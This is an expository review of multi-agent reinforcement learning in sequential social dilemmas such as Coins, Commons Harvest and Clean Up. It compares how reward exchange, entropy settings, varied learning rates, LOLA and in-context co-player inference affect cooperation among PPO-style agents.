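Cooperation is a single action in the matrix game, but in most real dilemmas it takes skill and many steps, and agents can cooperate to different degrees. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced games with these features in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They call a game a sequential social dilemma if some policies count as cooperating and others as defecting, and the long-run rewards of these policies form a matrix-game dilemma.

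Each player gets a reward of $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a social dilemma if $R>P$, $R>S$ and $2R>T+S$, and if players have at least one reason to defect, either greed or fear. Greed means that $T>R$, so a player gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one. Fear means that $P>S$, so a player does worse by cooperating with a defector than by also defecting. The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear.

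The agents in those early experiments used deep Q-networks, not PPO. In the game Gathering, two players picked apples and could temporarily remove each other with a beam. They became more aggressive when apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, two wolves earned more by catching prey together. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. An agent's behaviour therefore depends partly on which skill is easier to learn, which a payoff matrix doesn't show.

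Three later environments are now common tests:

- **Coins.** Two players each have a colour. Any coin earns its collector 1, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. If both players collect coins regardless of colour, they earn nothing on average.
- **Commons Harvest.** Seven players earn 1 per apple. In the version by Guo and colleagues, a picked apple regrows with a probability of 2.5% per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one and never with none. The player who takes the last apple gets its full value, while everyone loses the future harvest.
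- **Clean Up.** Seven players earn 1 per apple, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing directly, and anyone can pick the apples that result.

### How a Schelling diagram reveals a dilemma

A Schelling diagram has the number of cooperating co-players on its horizontal axis. One line shows what an additional agent earns by cooperating, and the other shows what it earns by defecting. For two players, each line has only two points, so a table can show the same information. The payoffs for Stag Hunt and Chicken come from Leibo and colleagues.

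| Game | Co-player defects: cooperate / defect | Co-player cooperates: cooperate / defect | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 / 1 | 3 / 5 | Fear and greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 / 1 | 4 / 3 | Fear |
| Chicken | 1 / 0 | 3 / 4 | Greed |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the defection line is higher at both points, yet full cooperation gives a higher payoff (3) than full defection (1). In Stag Hunt, the lines cross, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In Chicken, the equilibria are the two outcomes where one player cooperates and the other defects. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) explains how to read the equilibria off such diagrams.

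For larger games, researchers first have to train policies to represent cooperation and defection. Guo and colleagues trained cooperators with a common reward and defectors with individual rewards, then averaged their rewards over 30 episodes. They found mainly fear in Coins and in all three of their Commons Harvest layouts, and greed in Clean Up. In Harvest: Open, the layout without internal walls, a single defector severely reduced everyone else's rewards. In Clean Up, apples grew only when there were at least three cooperators, and a defector could then benefit from their work.

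These diagrams depend on the chosen networks as well as the game's rules. In Coins, an agent did better by cooperating with a cooperator, even though taking an extra coin always earns 1. This may be because the cooperative networks were better at collecting coins.

### From individual to common reward

Individual and common reward are two ends of a scale. Under reward exchange, each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent $i$ then learns from

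$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The reward is individual when $s=1$ and common when $s=1/n$, since every agent then receives the same amount. The exchange ratio is the weight on a co-player's reward divided by the weight on the agent's own, and it rises from 0 at $s=1$ to 1 at $s=1/n$.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator now earns $5s$, while mutual cooperation still earns 3. Against a defector, cooperating earns $5(1-s)$ and defecting earns 1. So cooperating earns more in both cases when $s$ is below 0.6. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures how strongly a game discourages cooperation with this kind of threshold, which is the largest share players can keep while resolving the dilemma.

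Guo and colleagues trained IPPO at five exchange ratios in all nine SocialJax environments. The table gives mean returns.

| Environment | Individual (0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
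| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Individual reward gave the lowest return in every environment. The amount of exchange needed varied widely. In Coop Mining, players can mine iron alone or gain more by mining gold together, and a ratio of 0.25 was enough. In Gift Refinement, a token triples when its owner gives it away, but the giver depends on others to give in return. Returns there kept rising up to common reward.

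The Coins results fit the game's payoffs. At a ratio of 0.25, each player keeps 80% of its reward, so taking the other player's coin is worth $0.8\times 1-0.2\times 2=0.4$, while leaving it for its owner is worth at most 0.2. At a ratio of 0.5, taking the coin is worth nothing and leaving it is worth up to a third. The return rises from 93 to 162 at this ratio.

### What the agents actually did

Returns don't show how agents behaved, so Guo and colleagues also designed a behavioural measure for each environment. The table compares individual and common reward on seven of these measures.

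| Environment and measure | Individual | Common |
|---|---|---|
| Coins: coins taken in the player's own colour | 100.8 | 164.1 |
| Harvest: Open: apples left on the map | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Harvest: Closed: apples left on the map | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Harvest: Partnership: apples left on the map | 1.4 | 17.8 |
| Mushrooms: mushrooms eaten that reward only the others | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| Gift Refinement: tokens received as gifts | 0.03 | 28.4 |
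| Arena: cooperative resources collected | 58.7 | 73.7 |

In Coins, the selfish agents had a total return of 39 and took about 101 coins of their own colour. Each coin of the other's colour lowers the total by 1, which implies that they also took about 62 of those. They therefore collected about 163 coins, almost as many as under common reward, but more than a third of these hurt the other player. They still took more of their own colour, perhaps because an agent loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour.

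In the Harvest environments, the selfish agents picked almost all the apples. However, leftover apples don't always indicate restraint, because agents may also fail to pick apples they could safely take. Social value orientation (SVO), another method that Guo and colleagues tested, penalises an agent when the balance between its own and others' rewards departs from a target angle. With the most altruistic target, SVO agents left 37.7 apples in Harvest: Open but achieved a return of only 255, compared with 420 for common-reward IPPO.

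In Clean Up, agents trained with social value orientation (SVO) earned a return of almost zero with a selfish target and 1,411 with an altruistic one. Guo and colleagues had tuned the penalty strength for the altruistic target, so the comparison favours that target.

MAPPO did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms but worse than common-reward IPPO in Gift Refinement and Harvest: Partnership. VDN, which adds up the agents' individual values, beat individual-reward IPPO in several environments but did poorly in the harder ones. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of a central critic because the training settings also differ. In Clean Up, for example, MAPPO's published settings use 4 parallel environments and 100 steps per batch, while IPPO's use 256 environments and 1,000 steps.

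Guo and colleagues' main IPPO learning curves come from agents that shared one network. They report essentially identical curves for separate networks, so their main findings may also hold for agents that learn separately.

### Why common reward can weaken learning

Common reward removes the conflict of interest, since any action that raises the team's total also raises every agent's reward. But it makes an agent's own contribution harder to detect. Suppose seven agents' rewards vary independently and by equal amounts. At exchange ratio $\rho$, the six co-players' rewards add noise with a standard deviation $\rho\sqrt 6$ times that of the agent's own reward, which is 0.6 times at $\rho = 0.25$, 1.2 times at $\rho = 0.5$ and 2.4 times under common reward.

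An agent can also receive a high common reward while doing nothing useful, so it has little reason to change. Guo and colleagues suggest that these problems explain why a ratio of 0.5 did better than common reward in Clean Up. Agents still need to exchange some reward there, because a full-time cleaner gets rewards only from apples that others pick.

The 0.5 result in Clean Up had a standard deviation of 340, compared with 90 for common reward, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In most other environments, common reward did about as well as partial exchange, or better, so its weaker learning signal isn't always a serious problem.

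### Separate PPO agents in the same dilemmas

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained PPO agents with separate networks in earlier versions of Commons Harvest, Clean Up and Mushrooms. They started with one player and gradually added more while continuing to train the same policies. All their results cover five training runs.

In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in every run, but the harvest collapsed in groups of five to seven. An agent gains the full value of each extra apple it takes, but bears a smaller share of the lost regrowth in a larger group. Willis and colleagues observed that overharvesting initially raised an agent's own reward, but once all the agents did it, they were all worse off.

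They then took the seven selfish policies and slowly increased reward exchange. The total return in Commons Harvest was 208 when agents kept 46% of their own reward, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. In Clean Up, the best return came when agents kept 25%. The thresholds of 29% in Commons Harvest and 25% in Clean Up correspond to exchange ratios of 0.4 and 0.5. Guo and colleagues also got their best Clean Up result at 0.5, although their Harvest: Open needed more exchange.

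Agents at higher exchange levels had also trained for longer, which could explain part of the improvement. To check this, Willis and colleagues trained new groups at fixed exchange levels, starting from policies that had learned alone. The groups learned to cooperate at the threshold and with a common reward, but not without exchange. The threshold gave better results than the common reward.

Giving the agents a common reward removed the conflict of interest but did not make them well coordinated. Seven players in Commons Harvest earned less in total than one player earned alone. They would all have earned more if six had stood in a corner while the seventh used the single-player policy.

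In recordings of Clean Up without reward exchange, three players cleaned the river at the start, left to pick apples once they appeared, and went back to cleaning only when pollution had stopped apples from growing. After training with exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples.

So selfish agents can learn to clean, whereas the selfish agents in SocialJax earned nothing in Clean Up. One likely reason for the difference is that Willis and colleagues started from a policy that could already clean and harvest. An untrained agent has trouble discovering that cleaning helps, because apples appear only after enough pollution is gone. The SocialJax agents may therefore have earned nothing because of poor exploration as well as conflicting interests.

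The Mushrooms environment is a clearer case of a learning failure. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the player who eats it, while a green one gives 2 split among all five players, or 0.4 each. But eating green mushrooms makes more of them grow, and everyone is rewarded when co-players eat those later. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms. PPO agents trained with all five players from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green ones arrives many steps later and through other agents' actions. Agents that began training alone, with co-players added gradually, learned to eat green ones.

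Reward exchange didn't help in that version of Mushrooms, and a Schelling diagram confirmed that it wasn't a social dilemma. Low returns under individual reward therefore don't by themselves show that agents' interests conflict.

### Power companies without a carbon price

In the simulated Italian electricity market, companies profit from burning gas while the emissions harm society. This problem is related to a social dilemma, but it isn't necessarily one among the companies, because nobody has shown that they would all earn more by investing in cleaner plants.

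When Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues removed the carbon price from gas plants' bids, the separately trained companies invested less on their own initiative in renewable energy and storage. They relied on existing gas plants for longer and built new ones. In the market design with the least support for green investment, removing the price raised emissions by 7% in the early years and 99% in the last years of the simulation. With the most support, the increases were 3% and 16%. In that design, companies built most new capacity under long-term contracts from public auctions even with the carbon price, so their investment depended less on the market price.

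These agents responded to their incentives, much as the selfish agents did in SocialJax. However, the model is weak evidence about whether independent PPO agents naturally compete or learn to restrain competition. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues, who introduced it in a 2025 study, searched extensively for hyperparameters that would produce outcomes consistent with competitive behaviour, so the competition resulted partly from their choice of hyperparameters.

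## Which training settings move self-interested agents towards cooperation?

Reward exchange makes agents cooperate by changing what each agent is rewarded for. A designer can also keep each agent's own reward and change how the agents learn. In the available studies, a higher entropy coefficient seems mostly to add random cooperation. Agents with varied learning rates, or agents that anticipate how their co-players will learn, can reach cooperation based on reciprocity, but the evidence for both comes from methods other than IPPO.

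When a co-player defects, agents that reciprocate withdraw some or all of their cooperation, so the defector gains little or nothing. Agents that cooperate at random keep cooperating at the same rate, so the defector gains from defecting.

### A game with a known threshold

The main studies of entropy use the spatial public goods game. They place 40,000 agents on a 200×200 grid, where each agent belongs to five overlapping groups of five neighbours. A cooperator contributes 1 to each of its five groups, and a defector contributes nothing. The game multiplies each group's pool by a factor $m$ and splits it equally among the five members.

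A cooperator therefore gets back $m/5$ of each unit it pays in. Over five groups, its own gain from cooperating is

$$5\left(\frac{m}{5}-1\right) = m-5$$

whatever the other agents do. Below $m=5$, defecting always earns more in the current round. At $m=4$, for example, each agent earns 15 if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects, but a lone defector among cooperators earns 16. Above $m=5$, cooperating pays even a completely selfish agent, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

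Four studies by overlapping research teams trained variants of PPO in this game. *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang et al., 2025) used a central critic that receives the whole grid. *LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gave each agent the average choice of its neighbours as an extra input. *TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) added a team term to the reward, and *PPO-ACT* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) trained the agents in an easier game first. In all four studies, the agents share one policy network. In all but *PPO-ACT*, they also observe the cooperation rate of the whole population, which a fully independent agent would not know.

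Three of the studies also ran ordinary PPO 50 times at each multiplier. Nearly all agents defected below $m=5$ and cooperated above it. Agents trained with MAPPO switched at the same point, so the central critic did not help them cooperate when defecting earned them more. Results varied between runs at exactly $m=5$, where an agent earns the same from either choice.

### Entropy lowers the threshold in some studies and raises it in others

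All four studies varied the entropy coefficient, with apparently conflicting results:

| Study | What the agents learned from | Effect of a higher entropy coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| *MAPPO-LCR*, tests of plain MAPPO | Own payoff, with a critic that receives the whole grid | Above 0.01, some cooperation below $m=5$, but slower convergence to full cooperation above it |
| *LMFPPO-UBP*, tests without punishment | Own payoff, with neighbourhood and global information | Cooperation from $m=4.6$ at 0.05 and from $m=4.5$ at 0.1 |
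| *TUC-PPO* | Own payoff plus a team term | Above 0.1, full cooperation needs a higher $m$ |
| *PPO-ACT*, second phase | Own payoff, after earlier training at $m=5$ | Above 0.001, cooperation is harder to reach |

Random choice explains much of this pattern. With exact gradients and an entropy coefficient of $c_2$, an agent whose choice affects only its current payoff settles where

$$\text{probability of cooperating} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(5-m)/c_2}}$$

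| Entropy coefficient | $m=4.5$ | $m=4.9$ | $m=5.1$ | $m=5.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.005% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 27% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 45% | 55% | 73% |

A higher entropy coefficient increases cooperation where defecting earns more reward and reduces it where cooperating earns more, as in the MAPPO results. Yang and colleagues suggest that entropy also gives the central critic more experience of cooperation, which helps the policy escape from defection. That may happen too, but randomness in the agents' actions could explain the results below $m=5$ without it. Making the trained agents always take their most probable action could separate the two explanations, because cooperation that came from randomness would disappear.

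The formula explains the *LMFPPO-UBP* results less well. It predicts only 0.03% cooperation at $m=4.6$ with a coefficient of 0.05, and 0.7% at $m=4.5$ with 0.1. Many PPO programs rescale advantages, which can make the entropy bonus stronger relative to the payoffs, so cooperation could be higher than the formula predicts. The extra input is unlikely to be the cause, because each agent already observed how many of its four neighbours cooperated, and the new input is that number divided by four.

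In *LMFPPO-UBP*, at exactly $m=5$, all the agents cooperated when the entropy coefficient was 0.01 and all defected when it was 0.001. The researchers conclude that moderate exploration helps agents find cooperative equilibria. But at $m=5$ an agent earns the same payoff whether it cooperates or defects, so this result can't show that entropy overcomes a temptation to defect.

### Why more randomness can also reduce cooperation

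In *TUC-PPO*, the added team term rewards an agent only when it cooperates, and rewards it more when its neighbours do too. When the team term and the agent's own payoff have equal weight, cooperating becomes the better choice at $m=3$ if all four neighbours cooperate and at $m=3.75$ if two do. In the experiments, reliable cooperation began at about $m=3.6$. The reward already favoured cooperation at that point, so more randomness mainly added defections.

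*MAPPO-LCR* moved the threshold with a similar change to the reward. It rewarded each agent for the number of cooperators in its group, which made an agent's own cooperation worth an extra 0.75. That should lower the threshold from 5 to 4.25, and the agents switched to full cooperation at 4.4. Neither method shows what effect entropy can have when agents learn only from their own payoffs.

In *PPO-ACT*, agents kept their own payoffs and still cooperated in some runs with the multiplier $m$ below 5. They trained for 1,000 iterations at $m=5$ and then continued at a lower multiplier. Each run ended with either all agents cooperating or all defecting. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cooperative runs was 66% to 90% at $m=4$ and 26% to 54% at $m=3.2$. Ordinary PPO always ended in defection at $m=4$.

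A likely reason is that the agents had almost stopped trying to defect. Suppose the first phase leaves a shared policy that defects with a probability of one in a million. Even with 40,000 agents, a defection occurs only about once in 25 time steps, so the batch contains little or no evidence that defecting increases an agent's reward. A higher entropy coefficient would produce more defections and let the agents discover this, which would explain why a coefficient above 0.001 made cooperation harder to reach. Yang and colleagues give a related explanation, that exploration disrupts the strategies learned in the first phase.

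This kind of cooperation can last for a long time in training and still be vulnerable to a defector. At $m=4$, an agent that switches to defection gains 1 per round unless its neighbours respond. In one run at $m=3$, where the gain is 2, every agent cooperated for a few iterations of the second phase, but all were defecting by iteration 27. A stronger test would place permanent defectors on the grid and measure whether their neighbours stop cooperating with them and whether the other agents keep cooperating with each other.

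Other settings had less consistent effects. In *PPO-ACT*, a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.96 produced the most cooperation in the second phase, while the clipping range and $\lambda$ made no difference within common ranges. In *TUC-PPO*, the learning rate and discount factor hardly mattered.

### Coopetition-Gym: restraint that entropy did not change

Another experiment shows that more entropy may have no visible effect. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents twenty environments in which agents both cooperate and compete, as companies do when they share a factory but sell rival products. One environment models the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD screens. In an extended version, each of two agents chooses how much to invest and how much of the shared gain to take for itself, from 0 to 1.

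IPPO agents usually ended up appropriating nothing. Pant and Yu suspected that the default entropy coefficient of 0.01 was too low, so they tried 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20 in one version of the game. At every value, the agents still ended up appropriating nothing in most seeds.

This looks like cooperation, but appropriating more would have raised each agent's immediate reward. Let $g$ be the shared gain, $\alpha_i$ the agent's normal share of it, $\beta$ the damage that appropriation does to the shared gain, and $\eta$ the fraction an appropriator captures. With two agents, the direct effect of a small increase in appropriation on agent $i$'s own payoff, per unit of increase, is

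$$g\left(\eta-\frac{\alpha_i\beta}{2}\right)$$

The entropy test used $\eta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$. Since $\alpha_i$ is at most 1, the expression is at least $0.35\,g$. The reward also includes a weighted part of the partner's payoff, but the gain is still positive even if the partner's loss is counted in full. Appropriation may reduce a company's later payoffs, because the environment also models trust between the companies.

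Pant and Yu describe IPPO's behaviour as a failure to explore. Their comparison with ISAC, another algorithm in which agents learn independently, supports this. With $\eta=0.4$ and $\beta=0.3$, ISAC agents ended with an appropriation level of about 0.42. In the wider comparison, IPPO agents appropriated nothing in most of the 25 versions of the game, with 30 seeds of each algorithm per version.

However, the entropy test covers only one version of the game and one hyperparameter, so it doesn't rule out a problem with settings, although Pant and Yu conclude that it does. The coefficients may also have been too small to matter. In the same group's original environments, the best learners averaged more than 60,000 per episode of at most 150 steps, or over 400 per step. If the extended game has similar payoffs and the program doesn't rescale them, the entropy bonus is negligible even at a coefficient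 of 0.20.

An agent that takes nothing, regardless of what its partner does, also can't deter the partner from taking more. So although its restraint isn't random, it fails the test of being paired with a partner that defects.

Pant and Yu tested defection directly, using agents with fixed behaviour instead of trained ones. All agents first cooperated at half strength, and then one stopped. In 504 tests with different switching times, the defector never gained at its partners' expense. This result comes from the environments' rules, so trained agents may cooperate there because defecting doesn't benefit them, without having learned to reciprocate.

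### Slow learners can preserve reciprocity

Giving agents different learning rates can change which strategies survive long enough to influence the others. Wolfe and Plotkin studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates gives up a payoff of $c$ and its co-player gains $b$. Learners that all had a rate of 0.2 ended up defecting. When their rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, still averaging 0.2, the population learned to cooperate.

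These agents used exact gradient ascent, not PPO. Each one adjusted its probability of cooperating after its co-player cooperates and its probability of cooperating after its co-player defects. The first measures how reliably it returns cooperation, and the second how readily it forgives defection. With varied learning rates, the population changed as follows.

1. At first, too few agents reciprocate strongly, so cooperating less pays. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time, while slow learners have changed much less.
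2. Slow learners now meet mostly defectors. Their gradient mainly lowers their forgiveness and hardly affects how they respond to cooperation, because they rarely see any.
3. Eventually no agent forgives defection, but some slow learners would still return cooperation. There are enough of them to make cooperation pay, so the other agents learn to return it too.
4. Once almost everyone returns cooperation, forgiving an occasional defection pays as well. Forgiveness rises until agents cooperate after about half of defections.

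The last strategy is generous tit-for-tat. With $b=1$ and $c=0.5$, two agents that use it each earn 0.499 per round, almost as much as two agents that always cooperate, while two defectors earn practically nothing.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested the mechanism by changing the learning rates at the start of step 3, when no agent forgave defection. A population that had learned with varied rates until then still became cooperative after all its agents switched to the same low rate, while one that had learned with equal rates still ended in defection after its agents switched to different rates. The outcome depended on whether enough agents still returned cooperation when step 3 began.

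### Does this cooperation survive defection?

Generous tit-for-tat removes the reason to defect, because a permanent defector earns 0.499 per round against it, exactly what it would earn by cooperating. But the agent playing generous tit-for-tat still cooperates with the defector half the time and loses about 0.25 per round. Ordinary tit-for-tat would lose almost nothing after the first round, although it can turn one accidental defection into a long series of retaliations.

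The cooperative population can also recover from disturbances if its learning rates vary. Wolfe and Plotkin randomly changed the strategies of some agents in 500 simulations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates. All agents always returned to fully reciprocating cooperation with varied rates, but none did with equal rates. The disturbed agents could still learn, so the simulations do not test the effect of agents that defect permanently.

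Like varied learning rates, small random noise in the updates can preserve enough reciprocators. With this noise, a population with equal learning rates approached generous tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair of learners still ended in mutual defection. PPO's gradients are noisy because they come from samples, but the result for pairs is a reason not to expect that noise to make two IPPO agents cooperate.

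Population size also matters when agents learn at different rates. With 1,000 agents, the outcome was almost completely predictable from the payoffs and the spread of learning rates. With ten agents, similar populations often reached different outcomes, because a small group may by chance contain too few slow learners that reciprocate. Most IPPO experiments in social dilemmas have ten agents or fewer.

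The starting strategies could be an even bigger obstacle. Wolfe and Plotkin's random starting strategies included some strong reciprocators, whereas newly initialised neural networks hardly reciprocate. Slow learners can preserve reciprocity only if they start with some, so giving untrained IPPO agents different learning rates may achieve nothing.

A more promising experiment would first train agents with varied partners, some of which reciprocate, and then let them learn together at different rates. Each agent would need to keep its own rate, because in a social dilemma a turn as the fast learner could erase the reciprocity an agent had preserved while learning slowly. Multi-timescale PPO, which Nekoei and colleagues tested on cooperative tasks, has agents regularly take turns learning at a different rate from the others. Unequal rates also help in some zero-sum games, but there they help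 because the fast learner stays close to a best response.

### The effect that independent gradients leave out

Independent learners could also cooperate if each accounted for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this by predicting the co-player's next update.

Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the two agents' expected returns, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ their policy parameters. Suppose agent 2 takes an ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\eta$:

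$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial\theta_2}$$

Agent 1's behaviour affects agent 2's return, so it also affects this step. LOLA adds that effect to agent 1's gradient. If each agent has a single parameter, the result is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_1}}_{\text{independent gradient}} + \underbrace{\eta\,\frac{\partial^2V_2}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}}_{\text{effect on the co-player's next update}}$$

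In the second term, the mixed derivative measures how agent 1 changes the direction of agent 2's learning. The other derivative measures how much agent 1 gains or loses when agent 2's policy changes. IPPO leaves out this term because agent 1's advantages come from the same batch as agent 2's data, and that batch ends before the update.

The extra term doesn't always favour cooperation. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $p$. If the agents learn their probabilities directly, the extra term is $-\eta(4-p)$, so agent 1 learns to defect faster. Defecting gains more against a cooperator, so if agent 1 cooperated more, it would only strengthen its co-player's incentive to defect.

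In a repeated game, agent 1 can instead make its cooperation conditional. Take Wolfe and Plotkin's game with $b=1$ and $c=0.5$. Agent 1 initially cooperates half the time whatever happened before, and so does agent 2. To keep the example simple, agent 2 can learn only a single overall probability of cooperating. The gradients for agent 1 are then:

| Probability that agent 1 learns | Independent gradient | Effect on agent 2's next update | Sum when $\eta=0.5$ |
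|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after cooperation | −0.25 | $+\eta$ | +0.25 |
| Cooperating after defection | −0.25 | $-\eta$ | −0.75 |

If agent 1 learns independently, it becomes less likely to cooperate whether agent 2 has cooperated or defected, because cooperating reduces its own reward and agent 2 does not respond within the game. If agent 1 anticipates agent 2's learning, it returns cooperation more often and forgives defection less often. This moves it towards tit-for-tat, which gives agent 2 a reason to learn to cooperate. In this example, agent 1 must assume that agent 2's learning rate is above 0.25, since a smaller change in agent 2 would not make up for the immediate loss of reward.

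If agent 2 always defects, agent 1's prediction is wrong but does little harm in this example. Agent 1 soon stops cooperating after agent 2 defects, and its willingness to return cooperation doesn't reduce its reward because agent 2 never cooperates. So anticipation can lead to a policy that isn't exploitable.

LOLA needs much more information than IPPO, however. A LOLA agent has to know or estimate its co-player's policy, reward, learning rule and learning rate, which real competitors would normally keep private. The calculation also uses second derivatives, which are harder to estimate from samples. When two LOLA agents train together, each wrongly assumes that the other takes ordinary gradient steps.

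LOLA's results can also vary widely between runs. Pant and Yu compared 16 learning algorithms, including LOLA. When they increased the number of seeds in a platform-business environment from seven to ten, the returns of LOLA and three other algorithms fell by 59% to 93%. In another environment, LOLA trained without numerical failures under all three reward types, unlike several other methods. These results are more informative about LOLA's reliability than about whether it learned to reciprocate.

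### Co-players that adapt within an episode

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefit of anticipation without calculating a co-player's update. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they train agents that use sequence models, which are networks that choose each action based on the history of the interaction so far. Such an agent can adapt to its co-player during an episode without changing its network weights, which is called in-context learning.

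Weis and colleagues train sequence-model agents with standard decentralised reinforcement learning against a varied set of co-players. An agent doesn't know in advance which co-player it will meet, so it has to infer this from the co-player's behaviour. The agents learn to work out a best response during the episode, in effect running a fast learning algorithm. Weis and colleagues conclude that combining sequence models with varied co-players is a scalable way to learn cooperation. They contrast it with earlier methods that assume a particular learning rule for co-players, or that strictly separate fast, naive learners from slower agents that learn to influence them.

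When a co-player adapts within an episode, ordinary policy gradients can include the effects of that adaptation. If agent 1 cooperates and its co-player becomes more cooperative a few rounds later, agent 1's own return rises before the batch ends. Even a weak response can be enough to favor cooperation if it lasts. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose both agents cooperate half the time and $\gamma=0.99$. Cooperating once then increases an agent's expected return if it raises the co-player's chance of cooperating by 5 percentage points in each of the next ten rounds.

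Whether this approach produces cooperation depends on which co-players the agents meet in training. A good in-context learner should defect against a permanent defector to protect itself, but defecting is also the best response to an agent that always cooperates. Training with too many unconditional cooperators could therefore teach an agent to exploit others, while too many defectors would give it little chance to learn when cooperation increases its reward. A varied set of co-players needs to include some that reward cooperation and punish defection.

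Testing a trained agent with a few simple partners would show which kind of cooperation it has learned. The table gives the behaviour to expect in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma after the agent has had time to identify its partner, with $c/b=0.5$ for generous tit-for-tat.

| What the agent has learned | With a permanent defector | With an unconditional cooperator | With tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
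| Random cooperation half the time | Cooperates half the time | Cooperates half the time | Cooperates half the time |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperates half the time | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Best response to each partner | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

Agents in any of the last three rows may cooperate with the agents they trained with, so a high cooperation rate within that group isn't enough to tell the three rows apart.
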